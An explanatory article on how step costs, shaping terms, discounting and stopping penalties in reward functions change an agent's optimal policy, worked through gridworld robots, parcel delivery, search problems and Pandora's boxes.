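# Penalties and shaping terms in utility functions: how added costs and rewards change what an agent does

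## What does it mean for an agent to maximise rewards and costs?

A utility function assigns a score to each possible outcome, with higher scores for better outcomes. An agent is any person or program that chooses actions, and it maximises the function when it chooses the actions with the highest expected score, which is the average score weighted by probability. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe rational choice, and engineers use them to build programs. In reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error, the program receives a number called the reward after each step, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects a large total reward. A cost or penalty is a negative reward.

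The designer chooses these numbers and can add to them, for example with a small penalty for every second a robot takes or a bonus for getting closer to its target. Some additions don't change the best behaviour, while others, which can look just as harmless, change it completely. We need a few definitions to explain why.

### A robot on a grid

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) teaches it with a robot on a board of three rows and four columns. The robot starts in the top left corner, and a wall fills one square in the middle. The bottom right corner is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square just above it is an exit with a reward of −1. Entering any other square gives a reward of −0.04. The robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and in each of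 the two directions at right angles to it with probability 0.1. If it bumps into a wall or the edge of the board, it stays where it is.

That description defines a Markov decision process. The squares are the *states* and the four moves are the *actions*. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of landing in each square after each move. For example, a robot in the top right corner that tries to go right stays put with probability 0.9 and slides down into the −1 exit with probability 0.1. The *rewards* are the +1, the −1 and the −0.04. The two exits are *terminal states*, where the run ends and the robot receives no further rewards or penalties. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present square and the chosen move, not on the route the robot took.

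If every move worked, the robot could follow a fixed list: down, down, right, right, right. With the slips, that list takes it along the intended route with probability 0.8⁵, about one run in three. Otherwise the robot may end up almost anywhere on the board, with instructions that no longer suit its position. A solution to a decision process therefore has to be a *policy*, a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state.

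### Returns and best policies

To compare policies, the designer needs one number for a whole run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an agent receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 over three steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. If the reward of 1 had come on the first step and the others had been 0, the return would have been 1.

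Gao gives two reasons for discounting. People generally prefer a reward today to the same reward tomorrow, and the process may end before a later reward arrives. A γ of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance, at each step, that the process ends before the next one. Discounting is also mathematically convenient. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, and so does a reward of 2, so plain sums cannot rank the two. With γ at 0.9, they add up to 10 and 20. Averaging the reward per step also keeps the numbers finite, but it gives every endless run with a finite total a score of zero, however large the total.

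An *optimal policy*, or best policy, is one with the highest expected return. Hahsler, in *MDP*, a set of worked course notes, compared three policies on the same grid with γ at 1, running each 1,000 times from the start square. A policy drawn at random never reached an exit. It scored −4 every time, which is the price of 100 steps, the point at which Hahsler cut the runs off. A hand-written rule, which goes straight to the row with the +1 exit and then along it, averaged 0.70. The optimal policy averaged 0.74. (A run with no slips would return 0.84: four ordinary squares at −0.04, then the +1.)

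So the hand-written rule looks nearly perfect only from the start square. In the corner beside the −1 exit, it sends the robot straight into that exit and does about 1.3 worse than the optimal policy. An optimal policy has to be the best available from every state, including states the agent rarely visits.

Hahsler could compute the optimal policy because the notes list every transition probability. The program repeatedly updated its estimate of the best return obtainable from each square, and the estimates settled after 58 sweeps through the board. A learning agent usually starts without those probabilities, so it tries actions, sees what rewards follow, and adjusts. The rule it ends up with is the *learned policy*. On a board this small, the learned policy may well be optimal. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, too many for any program to visit, so training produces a policy that is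 good in the positions the agent has practised and possibly poor in others.

The optimal policy depends only on the environment, the rewards and the discount factor, but the policy an agent learns also depends on the training method, the amount of experience and chance. A change to the rewards can make the optimal policy much harder to learn without changing the policy itself.

Writers in this field use "reward" and "utility" loosely. Hahsler uses "utility" for the expected discounted sum of rewards. Gao first calls the −0.04 a reward and then a small negative utility. It is clearer to use *reward* for the number at a single step, *return* for the sum over a run, and *utility function* for any function that scores whole outcomes or histories. The return is then one of many possible utility functions.

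### From preferences to rewards

A history is the full sequence of what an agent observed and did. A utility function can score a history in any way, and the score need not be a sum over steps. Decision theorists start with preferences rather than a utility function, and ask when numbers can represent those preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranks the holidays but doesn't show how strong each preference is. To measure that, we offer the person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff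 at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. The second scale is four times the first, plus one, and both represent the same preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this into a theorem in the 1940s. It requires four things of a person's preferences over lotteries:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
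- *Transitivity*: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into both of two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. Any other function that does the job has the form au + b, with a greater than zero. Mathematicians call this a positive affine change. The reason it is harmless takes one line: the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Every option gains the same b, and every gap between options stretches by the same factor a, so no choice changes. (A negative a would reverse every preference.)

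Other changes can alter which option the agent chooses, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. The agent prefers an even chance of 2 or 4, which averages 3, to an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but lifts the second gamble's average to 5, so the agent now prefers that one.

The theorem applies to histories as readily as to holidays. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states it for lotteries over a finite set of trajectories, another word for histories. The remaining step is to get from one number per history to one number per step, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how. Let the reward for a step be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far:

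reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

If the reward for each step is the change in utility over that step, the intermediate utilities cancel when the rewards are added up over a run, leaving the utility of the finished history minus the utility of the empty one. Any utility function on histories therefore amounts to a sum of rewards. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

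The rewards on Gao's grid are simpler, since each depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists only if the preferences satisfy a fifth condition. When the same step t is added to the start of two histories, the gap in utility between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) that depends on the step and not on the histories. Then u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the ordinary discounted return if γ(t) is the same for every step. The goal "finish within ten steps" fails this condition unless the agent's observations include a clock. An extra step at the start would make a run that finished on the tenth step miss the deadline, but not one that finished on the fifth. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar result by another route. In general, a per-step reward needs a per-step multiplier, and a plain sum is enough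 only for preferences that satisfy a further axiom of additivity.

This work builds on a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. The hypothesis is trivially true if a designer already knows exactly which policy to ask for. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out, a reward of +1 for each action that the policy prescribes and −1 for any other will produce it. The harder case is a designer who knows which outcomes are better but not how to reach them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a reward function then cannot encode goals that allow for values people cannot compare, or cannot measure on one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether it is better for two more people to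 learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Many philosophers deny that a rational person must have an answer.

The objection applies to penalties. A designer who rewards a robot for clean floors and subtracts a penalty for broken vases has set how much cleaning makes up for a broken vase, whether or not they meant to.

### The constant that is not a constant

Gao and Hahsler show how an added cost can leave an agent's behaviour unchanged. Gao counts the 0.04 cost of entering the square where the robot starts, and Hahsler does not. Under the optimal policy, the start square is therefore worth 0.705 in Gao and 0.745 in Hahsler, and the values of all the other ordinary squares also differ by 0.04. Because the extra cost is the same whatever the robot does, the two optimal policies are identical once Hahsler's board, which is drawn the other way up, is flipped to match Gao's.

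Adding the same constant to the reward at every step can change which option is best when the options differ in length. For example, suppose an agent can do a job quickly, in 2 steps with a reward of 1 at the end, or thoroughly, in 10 steps with a reward of 1.5 at the end. Without discounting, the thorough option is better. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the quick option is better, because it returns 0.8 and the thorough one returns 0.5.

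Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that adding a constant leaves preferences unchanged applies to a constant added once to the score of each whole history. Adding a constant k at every step instead changes the score of a history of T steps by kT. Long histories therefore change more than short ones, which gives a different utility function with different preferences. If every run lasts ten steps regardless of what the agent does, kT is the same for all of them and the best policy stays the same. The best policy also stays the same when runs never end and the discount factor γ is below 1, because every policy then gains k/(1 − γ), which is 1 for k = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The constant can change the best policy when the agent's choices affect how long the run lasts.

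Adding a constant k, positive or negative, to the reward at every step can change how policies rank when episodes can end, because the agent stops receiving k at a terminal state. If the agent kept receiving k at every step after the exit, with discounting, the original ranking would return. The same asymmetry appears in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, where preferences determine a utility function on histories up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, but determine a per-step reward only up to the multiplier.

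### Why designers add terms

Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case in which a designer has the preferences and an agent maximises a reward. The designer's utility function may then differ from the return that the agent maximises. How far they should differ depends on why the designer added a term. There are three different reasons for adding one, and nobody can tell from the formula alone which applies.

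A charge may reflect a cost that the designer really bears. Gao justifies the 0.04 charge on the grounds that moving takes time and energy. If the charge makes a shorter route the best one, then that route is the right answer, and the designer can check the size of the charge against an electricity bill.

A designer may also add a term to help the agent learn. An agent that gets +1 at a distant exit and 0 elsewhere receives only zeros until it reaches the exit by chance. A small bonus for each square it moves closer gives it earlier feedback, though the designer places no value on being near the exit. This bonus is a *shaping term*, and any change it makes to the best policy is a mistake. For example, a chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game. One family of shaping terms, potential-based shaping, has been proven not to change the best policy.

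A designer who worries that a capable program will do too much can also penalise it for every action, or for every step it keeps running, without minding the actions or the time as such. Like a penalty for a real loss, this one is meant to change the agent's behaviour. But it doesn't measure anything the designer loses, so the designer has to set its size by predicting how the agent will respond.

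The same −0.04 penalty for each step in a maze could serve any of these purposes, or two at once. It can reflect the value of the robot's time and also discourage a learner from wandering in circles. If the robot then takes the −1 exit because it is closer, that may be acceptable if the designer meant the penalty to reflect the value of time, but it is a bug if the designer meant it as a hint to the learner.

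## How does a cost per step change the best policy?

A delivery robot can either carry a parcel to its address, which takes ten steps and earns a reward of 1, or switch itself off immediately for a reward of 0. To encourage fast deliveries, its designer subtracts a cost c at every step until the run ends. Without discounting, a delivery returns 1 − 10c and switching off returns 0, so the two options are equally good at c = 0.1. Raising c from 0.09 to 0.11 therefore changes the best policy from delivering every parcel to delivering none.

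Suppose instead that half the addresses are wrong and the robot finds out only on arrival. A delivery then returns 0.5 − 10c on average, and the break-even cost drops to 0.05. At a cost of 0.07, the robot still delivers where the addresses are good, but it stops delivering where half of them are wrong. The designer also gains nothing from a cost below the break-even point, because the robot has no faster route to switch to.

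### Five policies on one board

The grid from the previous section, with the +1 exit in the bottom right corner and the −1 exit directly above it, gives the robot more to choose between. Gao keeps the board and the slips fixed, leaves out discounting, and changes only the reward for ordinary squares. Five policies result, and they differ mainly in three squares near the −1 exit:

| Policy | Reward per ordinary square | Third square of the top row | Square left of the −1 exit | Corner above the −1 exit |
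|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave | above 0 | any direction | left | up |
| No risk | −0.0221 to 0 | left | left | up |
| Cautious | −0.04 | left | down | left |
| Short route | −0.4278 to −0.0850 | down | down | left |
| Nearest exit | below −1.6284 | right | down (right below about −1.65) | down |

Under the no-risk policy, a robot in the square left of the −1 exit pushes left against the wall in the middle. It can slip only at right angles to the direction it pushes, so it cannot fall into the exit on its right. Each attempt has a 0.2 chance of moving it up or down to safety, so it needs five attempts on average. In the corner above the exit, it pushes up against the edge and needs ten attempts on average. When the cost per step is close to zero, these extra steps lower the robot's expected total reward by less than the risk of falling into the exit would.

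At −0.04 per step, avoiding the risk of the −1 exit is no longer worth the extra moves, so the robot moves down past that exit and accepts a 0.1 chance of slipping into it at each attempt. It still avoids the top route. If it slips to the right on its first move, it turns back and goes down the left side. Under the short-route policy, it instead continues along the top row and down past the −1 exit, because the added penalty for turning back outweighs the danger. When the penalty per step exceeds about 1.63, the robot sets off along the top row from the start and leaves by the −1 exit if it can, since that exit is one move closer.

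With a positive reward per square the robot never leaves. It earns something at every step, and either exit would end the income.

These ranges come from *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which prints the board the other way up. Two of the printed limits are slightly off. Solving the equations exactly gives −0.4526 instead of −0.4278 for the end of the short-route range, and −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 for the last change of policy. The last change is in the square left of the −1 exit. Gao has the robot go down from there even when the cost per step is very high, reasoning that the +1 exit is better on average. Going down earns 0.75 on average and takes 2.33 steps, while going straight into the −1 exit earns −0.78 and takes 1.40. The detour therefore gains 1.53 for 0.93 extra steps, so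 it is worthwhile only if the cost per step is below 1.65.

The newer version of the chapter, which Hahsler follows, has the same thresholds because the only difference is that the step cost applies one fewer time in every run.

### Why a higher cost never lengthens the best run

An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* asks for all the thresholds on this board and gives a hint: the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward per step. To see why, separate what a policy earns from what it pays. Let G be the expected task reward, meaning everything the run earns before costs, and let L be the expected number of steps. Without discounting,

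expected return = G − cL

G and L depend on the policy and the environment but not on c. For the parcel robot, delivering has G = 1 and L = 10, and switching off has G = 0 and L = 0.

Now take two costs, a low one c₁ and a higher one c₂. Let policy 1 be best at the low cost, with task reward G₁ and length L₁, and let policy 2 be best at the high cost, with G₂ and L₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own cost:

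G₁ − c₁L₁ ≥ G₂ − c₁L₂

G₂ − c₂L₂ ≥ G₁ − c₂L₁

Add the two lines. The task rewards cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(c₂ − c₁)(L₁ − L₂) ≥ 0

Since c₂ is larger than c₁, L₁ must be at least as large as L₂, so raising the cost per step never makes the best policy take more steps on average. By the first inequality, G₁ − G₂ is at least c₁(L₁ − L₂), which cannot be negative if c₁ is zero or more. In that case, raising the cost never increases the expected task reward either.

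The proof doesn't depend on grids or robots, but it does require both lengths to be finite. *Making Complex Decisions* calls a policy *proper* if it is certain to reach a terminal state eventually, and L is finite for proper policies on a board like this one. The never-leave policy is improper, and its undiscounted return is infinite if squares give any positive reward. Standard solution methods can fail when improper policies exist.

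The cost must also be the same everywhere. In another of the chapter's exercises, each step costs 1 in state A and 2 in state B. In either state, the agent can try to leave for good, which works one time in ten, or try to cross to the other state, which works eight times in ten. From B, trying to leave directly takes 10 steps on average and costs 20. Crossing to A first takes 11.25 steps on average but costs 12.5. The longer route is better because the agent spends most of its steps in A, where each step costs less.

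### Why behaviour jumps

Plot the expected return of one policy against c and the result is a straight line that starts at G and falls with slope L. The grid has nine ordinary squares and four moves, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 policies that fix one move per square, and as many lines. The best policy at any cost is whichever line is highest there. Along most of the axis the same line stays on top and nothing changes. The best policy switches only where two lines cross, at

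c = (G₁ − G₂) / (L₁ − L₂)

For a robot that starts in the top left corner, the exact solution gives these policies:

| Cost per step | Task reward G | Length L | Chance of reaching the +1 exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0274 | 1.000 | 7.68 | 100% |
| 0.0274 to 0.0850 | 0.973 | 6.68 | 98.6% |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | 0.946 | 6.36 | 97.3% |
| 0.4526 to 0.7311 | 0.929 | 6.33 | 96.4% |
| 0.7311 to 1.5643 | 0.622 | 5.91 | 81.1% |
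| 1.5643 to 1.6497 | −0.589 | 5.13 | 20.6% |
| above 1.6497 | −0.780 | 5.02 | 11.0% |

Two more thresholds, at step costs of 0.0221 and 0.0448, change the best move only in squares that a robot following the best policy from the top left never reaches at those costs. With these included, the board has ten different best policies, including the one in which the robot never leaves. This agrees with the textbook, which draws four policies for different cost ranges and mentions six others.

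Raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but raising it from 1.56 to 1.57 cuts the chance of reaching the good exit from 81% to 21%. At the cost where the best policy switches, the old and new policies have the same return, about −8.6, so a designer who watches only the return sees a smooth decline and misses the change in behaviour. Above 1.65, raising the cost further doesn't change the behaviour, because no other policy on this board gets the robot out faster.

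At early thresholds, the robot can save steps while giving up little task reward. At 0.0274, it gives up 0.027 of task reward to save one step on average. At 1.5643, it gives up 1.21 to save about three quarters of a step. The robot loses more reward per step saved with each successive switch, because it switches exactly when c equals the reward lost per step saved. Whether a switch is desirable depends on whether c measures a real loss. If the owner really loses 1.6 with each step, leaving by the bad exit is the right decision.

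### When the cost makes no difference

As the previous section showed, a constant cost per step does not change the best policy when all runs have the same length, or when runs are endless and discounted. If the designer applies the cost for all ten steps, even after the parcel robot has switched off, its runs all have the same length and it goes back to delivering, however large the cost is.

With discounting, the rule keeps its form but counts steps differently. A run of T steps pays

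c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

so the expected value of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) takes the place of L, and G becomes the discounted task reward. With γ = 0.95, ten steps count as about 8. The two-line proof goes through as before: a higher cost never raises the discounted number of steps. For a run that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to nothing and the total charge is c/(1 − γ), the same for every endless run.

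Without discounting, a designer can rank policies that run forever by their average reward per step. A constant cost of c per step lowers each of these averages by c, so their ranking doesn't change here either.

### A cost compared with a discount

Discounting also favours speed. In the previous section's example, a quick job earned a reward of 1 in 2 steps and a thorough one earned 1.5 in 10. A cost above 0.0625 per step makes the quick job better, and so does a discount factor below about 0.95. A designer concerned only with this choice could use either.

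A cost per step and a discount have different effects when the robot can also switch off for a return of 0. If each step costs more than 0.5, even the quick job has a negative return, so the robot switches off. No discount factor above zero has that effect. With γ at 0.9, the parcel that arrives on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. With γ at 0.5, it is worth 0.002, which is still better than 0. Discounting multiplies a later gain by a positive number, so the gain stays positive, while subtracting a cost at each step can take the total below zero.

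Discounting and step costs also have opposite effects when the future is bad. Suppose both exits on the grid gave a reward of −1. With a discount and no step cost, the robot would stay on the board forever, because a loss postponed indefinitely has a discounted value of zero. With a step cost and no discount, it would head for an exit as fast as it could, because delay wouldn't reduce the loss at the exit and each extra step would add to the total.

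Designers often use both a cost per step and a discount, and the two interact. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of cost add up to 6.5c while the parcel is worth only 0.39, so the break-even cost falls from 0.1 to about 0.06. The discount shrinks the parcel's reward more than the costs, most of which come earlier. Discounting also changes the effect of a positive reward per square, which would otherwise keep the robot on the board however small it was. At γ = 0.9, a robot that collects r per square forever gets only r/(1 − γ) = 10r, so it does better by leaving through the +1 exit unless r is above 0.1.

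Unlike both of these, a fixed time limit makes the best move in a given square depend on how many moves are left. *Making Complex Decisions* considers a robot in the third square of the top row. With three moves left, it must go straight down past the −1 exit to have any chance of reaching +1, but with a hundred left, it can take the safe way round. A constant cost per step never creates this dependence, because the cost already incurred is the same whichever move the robot makes next.

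### Costs can make learning faster

So far the robot has known the board, but a learner that doesn't know it can benefit from a cost for a separate reason. There are two common ways to represent the task of reaching a goal. A *goal-reward* representation gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An *action-penalty* representation subtracts 1 for each action until the agent reaches the goal. When each action's outcome is certain and the goal is reachable, discounted goal rewards and undiscounted action penalties lead to the same best policy, taking the shortest path, but they can differ greatly in how long a learner takes to find it.

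A robot is trying to reach the end of a corridor with ten doors. Each door has two handles, one that opens it and one that sends the robot back to the start. The robot uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With a goal reward, all the estimates start at zero and stay there until the robot first reaches the end, so until then it chooses at random. It needs ten correct choices in a row, which takes 2,046 choices on average. With twenty doors, it takes over two million.

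With an action penalty, the robot's estimate for a handle drops below zero as soon as it tries that handle. The estimate for the untried handle is still zero, which is higher, so the robot tries that one next. The penalty therefore makes the robot favour whatever it has explored least, even before it has found the goal.

Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising each action makes reaching a goal tractable for a learner with no prior knowledge, without any extension to the learning method. Earlier research had concluded that, unless the method was extended, such a learner could need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. Koenig and Simmons gave tight bounds for Q-learning and a variant of it, and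 showed that learners do better still if they build a model of what their actions do or start with some knowledge of the layout.

They prove that changing the initial estimates also works, and this may be the better tool for a designer who cares only about learning speed. If untried actions start with high estimates, each attempt that earns nothing lowers that action's estimate, and the robot moves on to something new, just as it does under a penalty. The best policy stays the same because the rewards haven't changed.

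The choice of representation matters more when actions can go wrong. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied robots that must avoid traps, such as a staircase indoors or a steep slope outdoors. Reaching the goal comes first and saving time second. Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps, and a short cut takes 2 steps but leaves the robot stuck for ever one time in ten. The two representations, each with and without discounting, give four cases:

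- With a goal reward and no discounting, the safe route scores 1 and the short cut 0.9. The robot takes the safe route, but it would be just as content with a safe route of 200 steps.
- With a goal reward and γ at 0.9, the safe route scores 0.14 and the short cut 0.81, so the robot risks the trap.
- With a penalty of 1 per action and γ at 0.9, being stuck for ever costs only 10. The safe route costs 8.8 and the short cut 2.7 on average, so the robot again risks the trap.
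- With a penalty of 1 per action and no discounting, being stuck costs an unlimited amount. The robot takes the safe route and prefers shorter safe routes to longer ones.

Only the undiscounted penalty matches what the designer wants here. But if every route carries some risk of a trap, they all score minus infinity and the penalty cannot rank them. The penalty also works only if the stuck robot keeps incurring it. A cost per step rewards ending the run early, so if a fall down the stairs ends the run, the short cut incurs a total penalty of just 2, compared with 20 for the safe route, and the robot heads for the stairs.

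## Why can a small penalty make an agent stop?

A program looks for a cheap flight by requesting quotes one at a time. Its designer adds a small penalty to keep it from searching forever. How the program responds depends on what the penalty applies to.

If a program shopping for a ticket receives a small penalty for each quote it requests, it stops once it holds a quote so good that another request probably won't improve on it enough to outweigh the penalty, which is *finishing*. If every second of running carries a small penalty and the program can end the run itself, it may shut down without buying a ticket, which is *quitting*. If only requests are penalized, the program may stay switched on without ever sending one, which is *idling*.

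| | What the designer charges for | When the agent stops | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | each further attempt | its result is good enough | the task is done |
| Quitting | every step until the run ends | ending now costs less than carrying on | the run is over and the task is not done |
| Idling | each action | no action is worth its cost | the run continues and the task is not done |

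All three look alike from the outside at first, because the requests stop in each case. But their causes differ, and a designer who wants the first can easily get one of the others.

### Finishing: search with a cost per draw

Suppose an agent draws offers that are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and higher values better. Each draw carries a penalty of c. After seeing an offer, the agent either accepts it and stops or draws again.

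Let X be the next offer and z the one in hand. Another draw helps only if X is above z, and then it helps by X − z. The agent is indifferent between stopping and drawing once more when the average improvement equals the cost:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The chance of beating z is 1 − z, and the average improvement when that happens is (1 − z)/2. The right-hand side is therefore (1 − z)²/2, which gives

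z = 1 − √(2c)

The agent accepts the first offer of at least z. With a penalty of c = 0.005 per draw, z is 0.9, so one offer in ten meets this threshold and the search takes ten draws on average. The accepted offer averages 0.95 and the penalties average 0.05 in total, so a search is worth 0.9 on average. This equals z because the lowest offer worth accepting has the same value as a new search.

| Cost per draw | Lowest acceptable offer | Average number of draws | Average accepted offer | Average total cost |
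|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

When the cost c is 0, the threshold z is 1. The chance of drawing exactly 1 is zero, so the agent never stops. No policy is best in this case, because a slightly higher threshold always improves on any threshold below 1, but an agent that rejects everything ends up with nothing. With any positive cost, however small, the best threshold is below 1, so the agent eventually stops. The size of the cost only determines how good an offer must be for the agent to accept it. For the agent to make ten times as many draws on average, the cost must be a hundred times smaller.

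A discount can do the same job. With free draws and γ at 0.99, the agent accepts anything above about 0.87.

The rule doesn't depend on what the agent has already spent. After forty bad offers at 0.005 each, it has spent 0.2, but it should still turn down an offer of 0.89, because the next draw has the same cost and the same prospects as the first. *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on stopping problems, proves that being able to go back to earlier offers also makes no difference, because an offer that was too low when it arrived is still too low later.

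The search takes ten draws on average, but about one search in 200 takes more than fifty. For the search to end, the expected improvement from continuing must eventually fall below the penalty. An agent that receives a reward of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.005 for each step of work has no reason to stop. Offers don't need an upper limit, though. The chapter proves that a best stopping rule exists whenever independent offers from the same known distribution have a finite variance.

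When an agent stops also depends on its beliefs about the offers. McCall (1970) applied the rule in *Economics of Information and Job Search* to an unemployed worker who pays a cost for each job offer. A worker who overestimates the wages on offer sets z too high and searches too long, while one who underestimates them settles too early or never looks. In the example above, suppose the agent believes the highest possible offer is 1 when it is actually 0.95. It holds out for at least 0.9 and takes 19 draws on average instead of ten. If no offer reaches 0.9 and the agent never revises its belief, it searches forever and incurs the penalty on every draw. McCall also outlines a policy that avoids this by having the worker update the estimate of wages as offers come in.

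### From statistical tests to Pandora's boxes

The theory of optimal stopping began in statistics. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Abraham Wald studied tests in which the statistician looks at observations one at a time and decides after each whether to stop. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick penalized both sampling and wrong decisions, and described the best rule for balancing the two. According to the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, Snell extended the theory in 1952 to stopping problems that don't involve statistics.

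Suppose an inspector must accept or reject a batch of parts and loses 1 for a wrong decision. If the chance that the batch is faulty is 10%, accepting it loses 0.1 on average. Even a perfect test could save only 0.1, so a test with a larger penalty isn't worth running. If imperfect tests carried no penalty, the inspector could keep testing forever, because some doubt would always remain.

Russo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces*, train neural networks to make this kind of decision. One of their tasks is to find the peak copper concentration in an area from a few soil measurements. The network loses 1 point for each query and receives a larger reward in proportion to its chance of giving a good enough answer. Stopping is one of its actions, and it stops when the estimated value of doing so is at least that of the best further query. If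 the reward is 100 times the chance of a good enough answer, one more query is worth making only if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the problem for options that differ from one another. In his version, a searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and range of possible rewards, and may keep only the best reward she finds. Each box has a *reservation price*, the z from the equation above calculated for that box alone. Pandora opens the boxes in order from highest price to lowest and stops when her best reward so far is above the price of every box still closed.

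The rule can put the option that is worth less on its own first. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies to make the same product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 one time in five, and otherwise nothing. Leaving out Weitzman's delays and interest rate, alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone 28, but the firm should try omega first. If it starts with alpha, omega is still worth trying whether alpha saves 100 or 55, so the firm pays for both. If it starts with omega and succeeds, it doesn't need to pay for alpha. That saves 15 one time in five, so starting with omega is worth 78 and starting with alpha 75. The reservation prices are 140 for omega and 70 for alpha, so the rule puts omega first. A penalty on search can therefore lead an agent to try an unlikely option with a large payoff first, because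 an early success lets it stop.

### Quitting: a cost per step is a bonus for ending

In the search problem, the agent pays for attempts and can stop only by accepting an offer or declining to search. A cost per step works differently, since it runs until the run ends, whatever the agent is doing. With discounting, the cost of a run of T steps, worked out in the previous section, splits into two terms:

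−c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = −c/(1 − γ) + γᵀ · c/(1 − γ)

The first term on the right is the total penalty for running forever. It is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best. The second term is positive and equals the value of a single bonus of c/(1 − γ), which the agent receives one step after the last penalty if the run ends, and never receives otherwise.

A penalty of c per step therefore has the same effect on behaviour as replacing it with a bonus of c/(1 − γ) for ending the run. With c = 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 for γ = 0.9, 1 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.999. A typical reward for reaching a goal is 1. A penalty that looks negligible beside the goal reward at any one step can equal or exceed that reward when added up over the future the agent takes into account.

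Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel and 0 for switching itself off, which takes one step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and no cost per step, it delivers the parcel however far away the address is. With a cost of 0.01 per step, it delivers to addresses up to 70 steps away and switches itself off for anything further. If the robot instead gets a bonus of 1 for any kind of ending, it collects that bonus for switching itself off, crashing or falling down the stairs as well as for delivering the parcel.

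A penalty for bad endings helps only if it is large enough. If the penalty for crashing is 0.5, a robot that cannot reach its goal still prefers crashing to running forever, because crashing on the next step brings a total penalty of 0.51 and running forever brings a total of 1.

Without discounting there is no finite bonus, because an agent that runs for ever accumulates an infinite penalty. Each step the agent cuts from a run still reduces its total penalty by c, and that reduction produced the jumps in behaviour on the grid.

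A positive reward per step instead gives the agent an incentive to continue. An agent that receives k at every step loses k/(1 − γ) in discounted future reward when the episode ends, even if it ends in success.

### The same bonus in imitation learning

A designer can create an ending bonus by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent earns more when its moves look like the expert's. The designer sets no explicit cost per step. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that one common formula for this reward is never negative and another is never positive, while the state after the end of a run gets zero in both cases.

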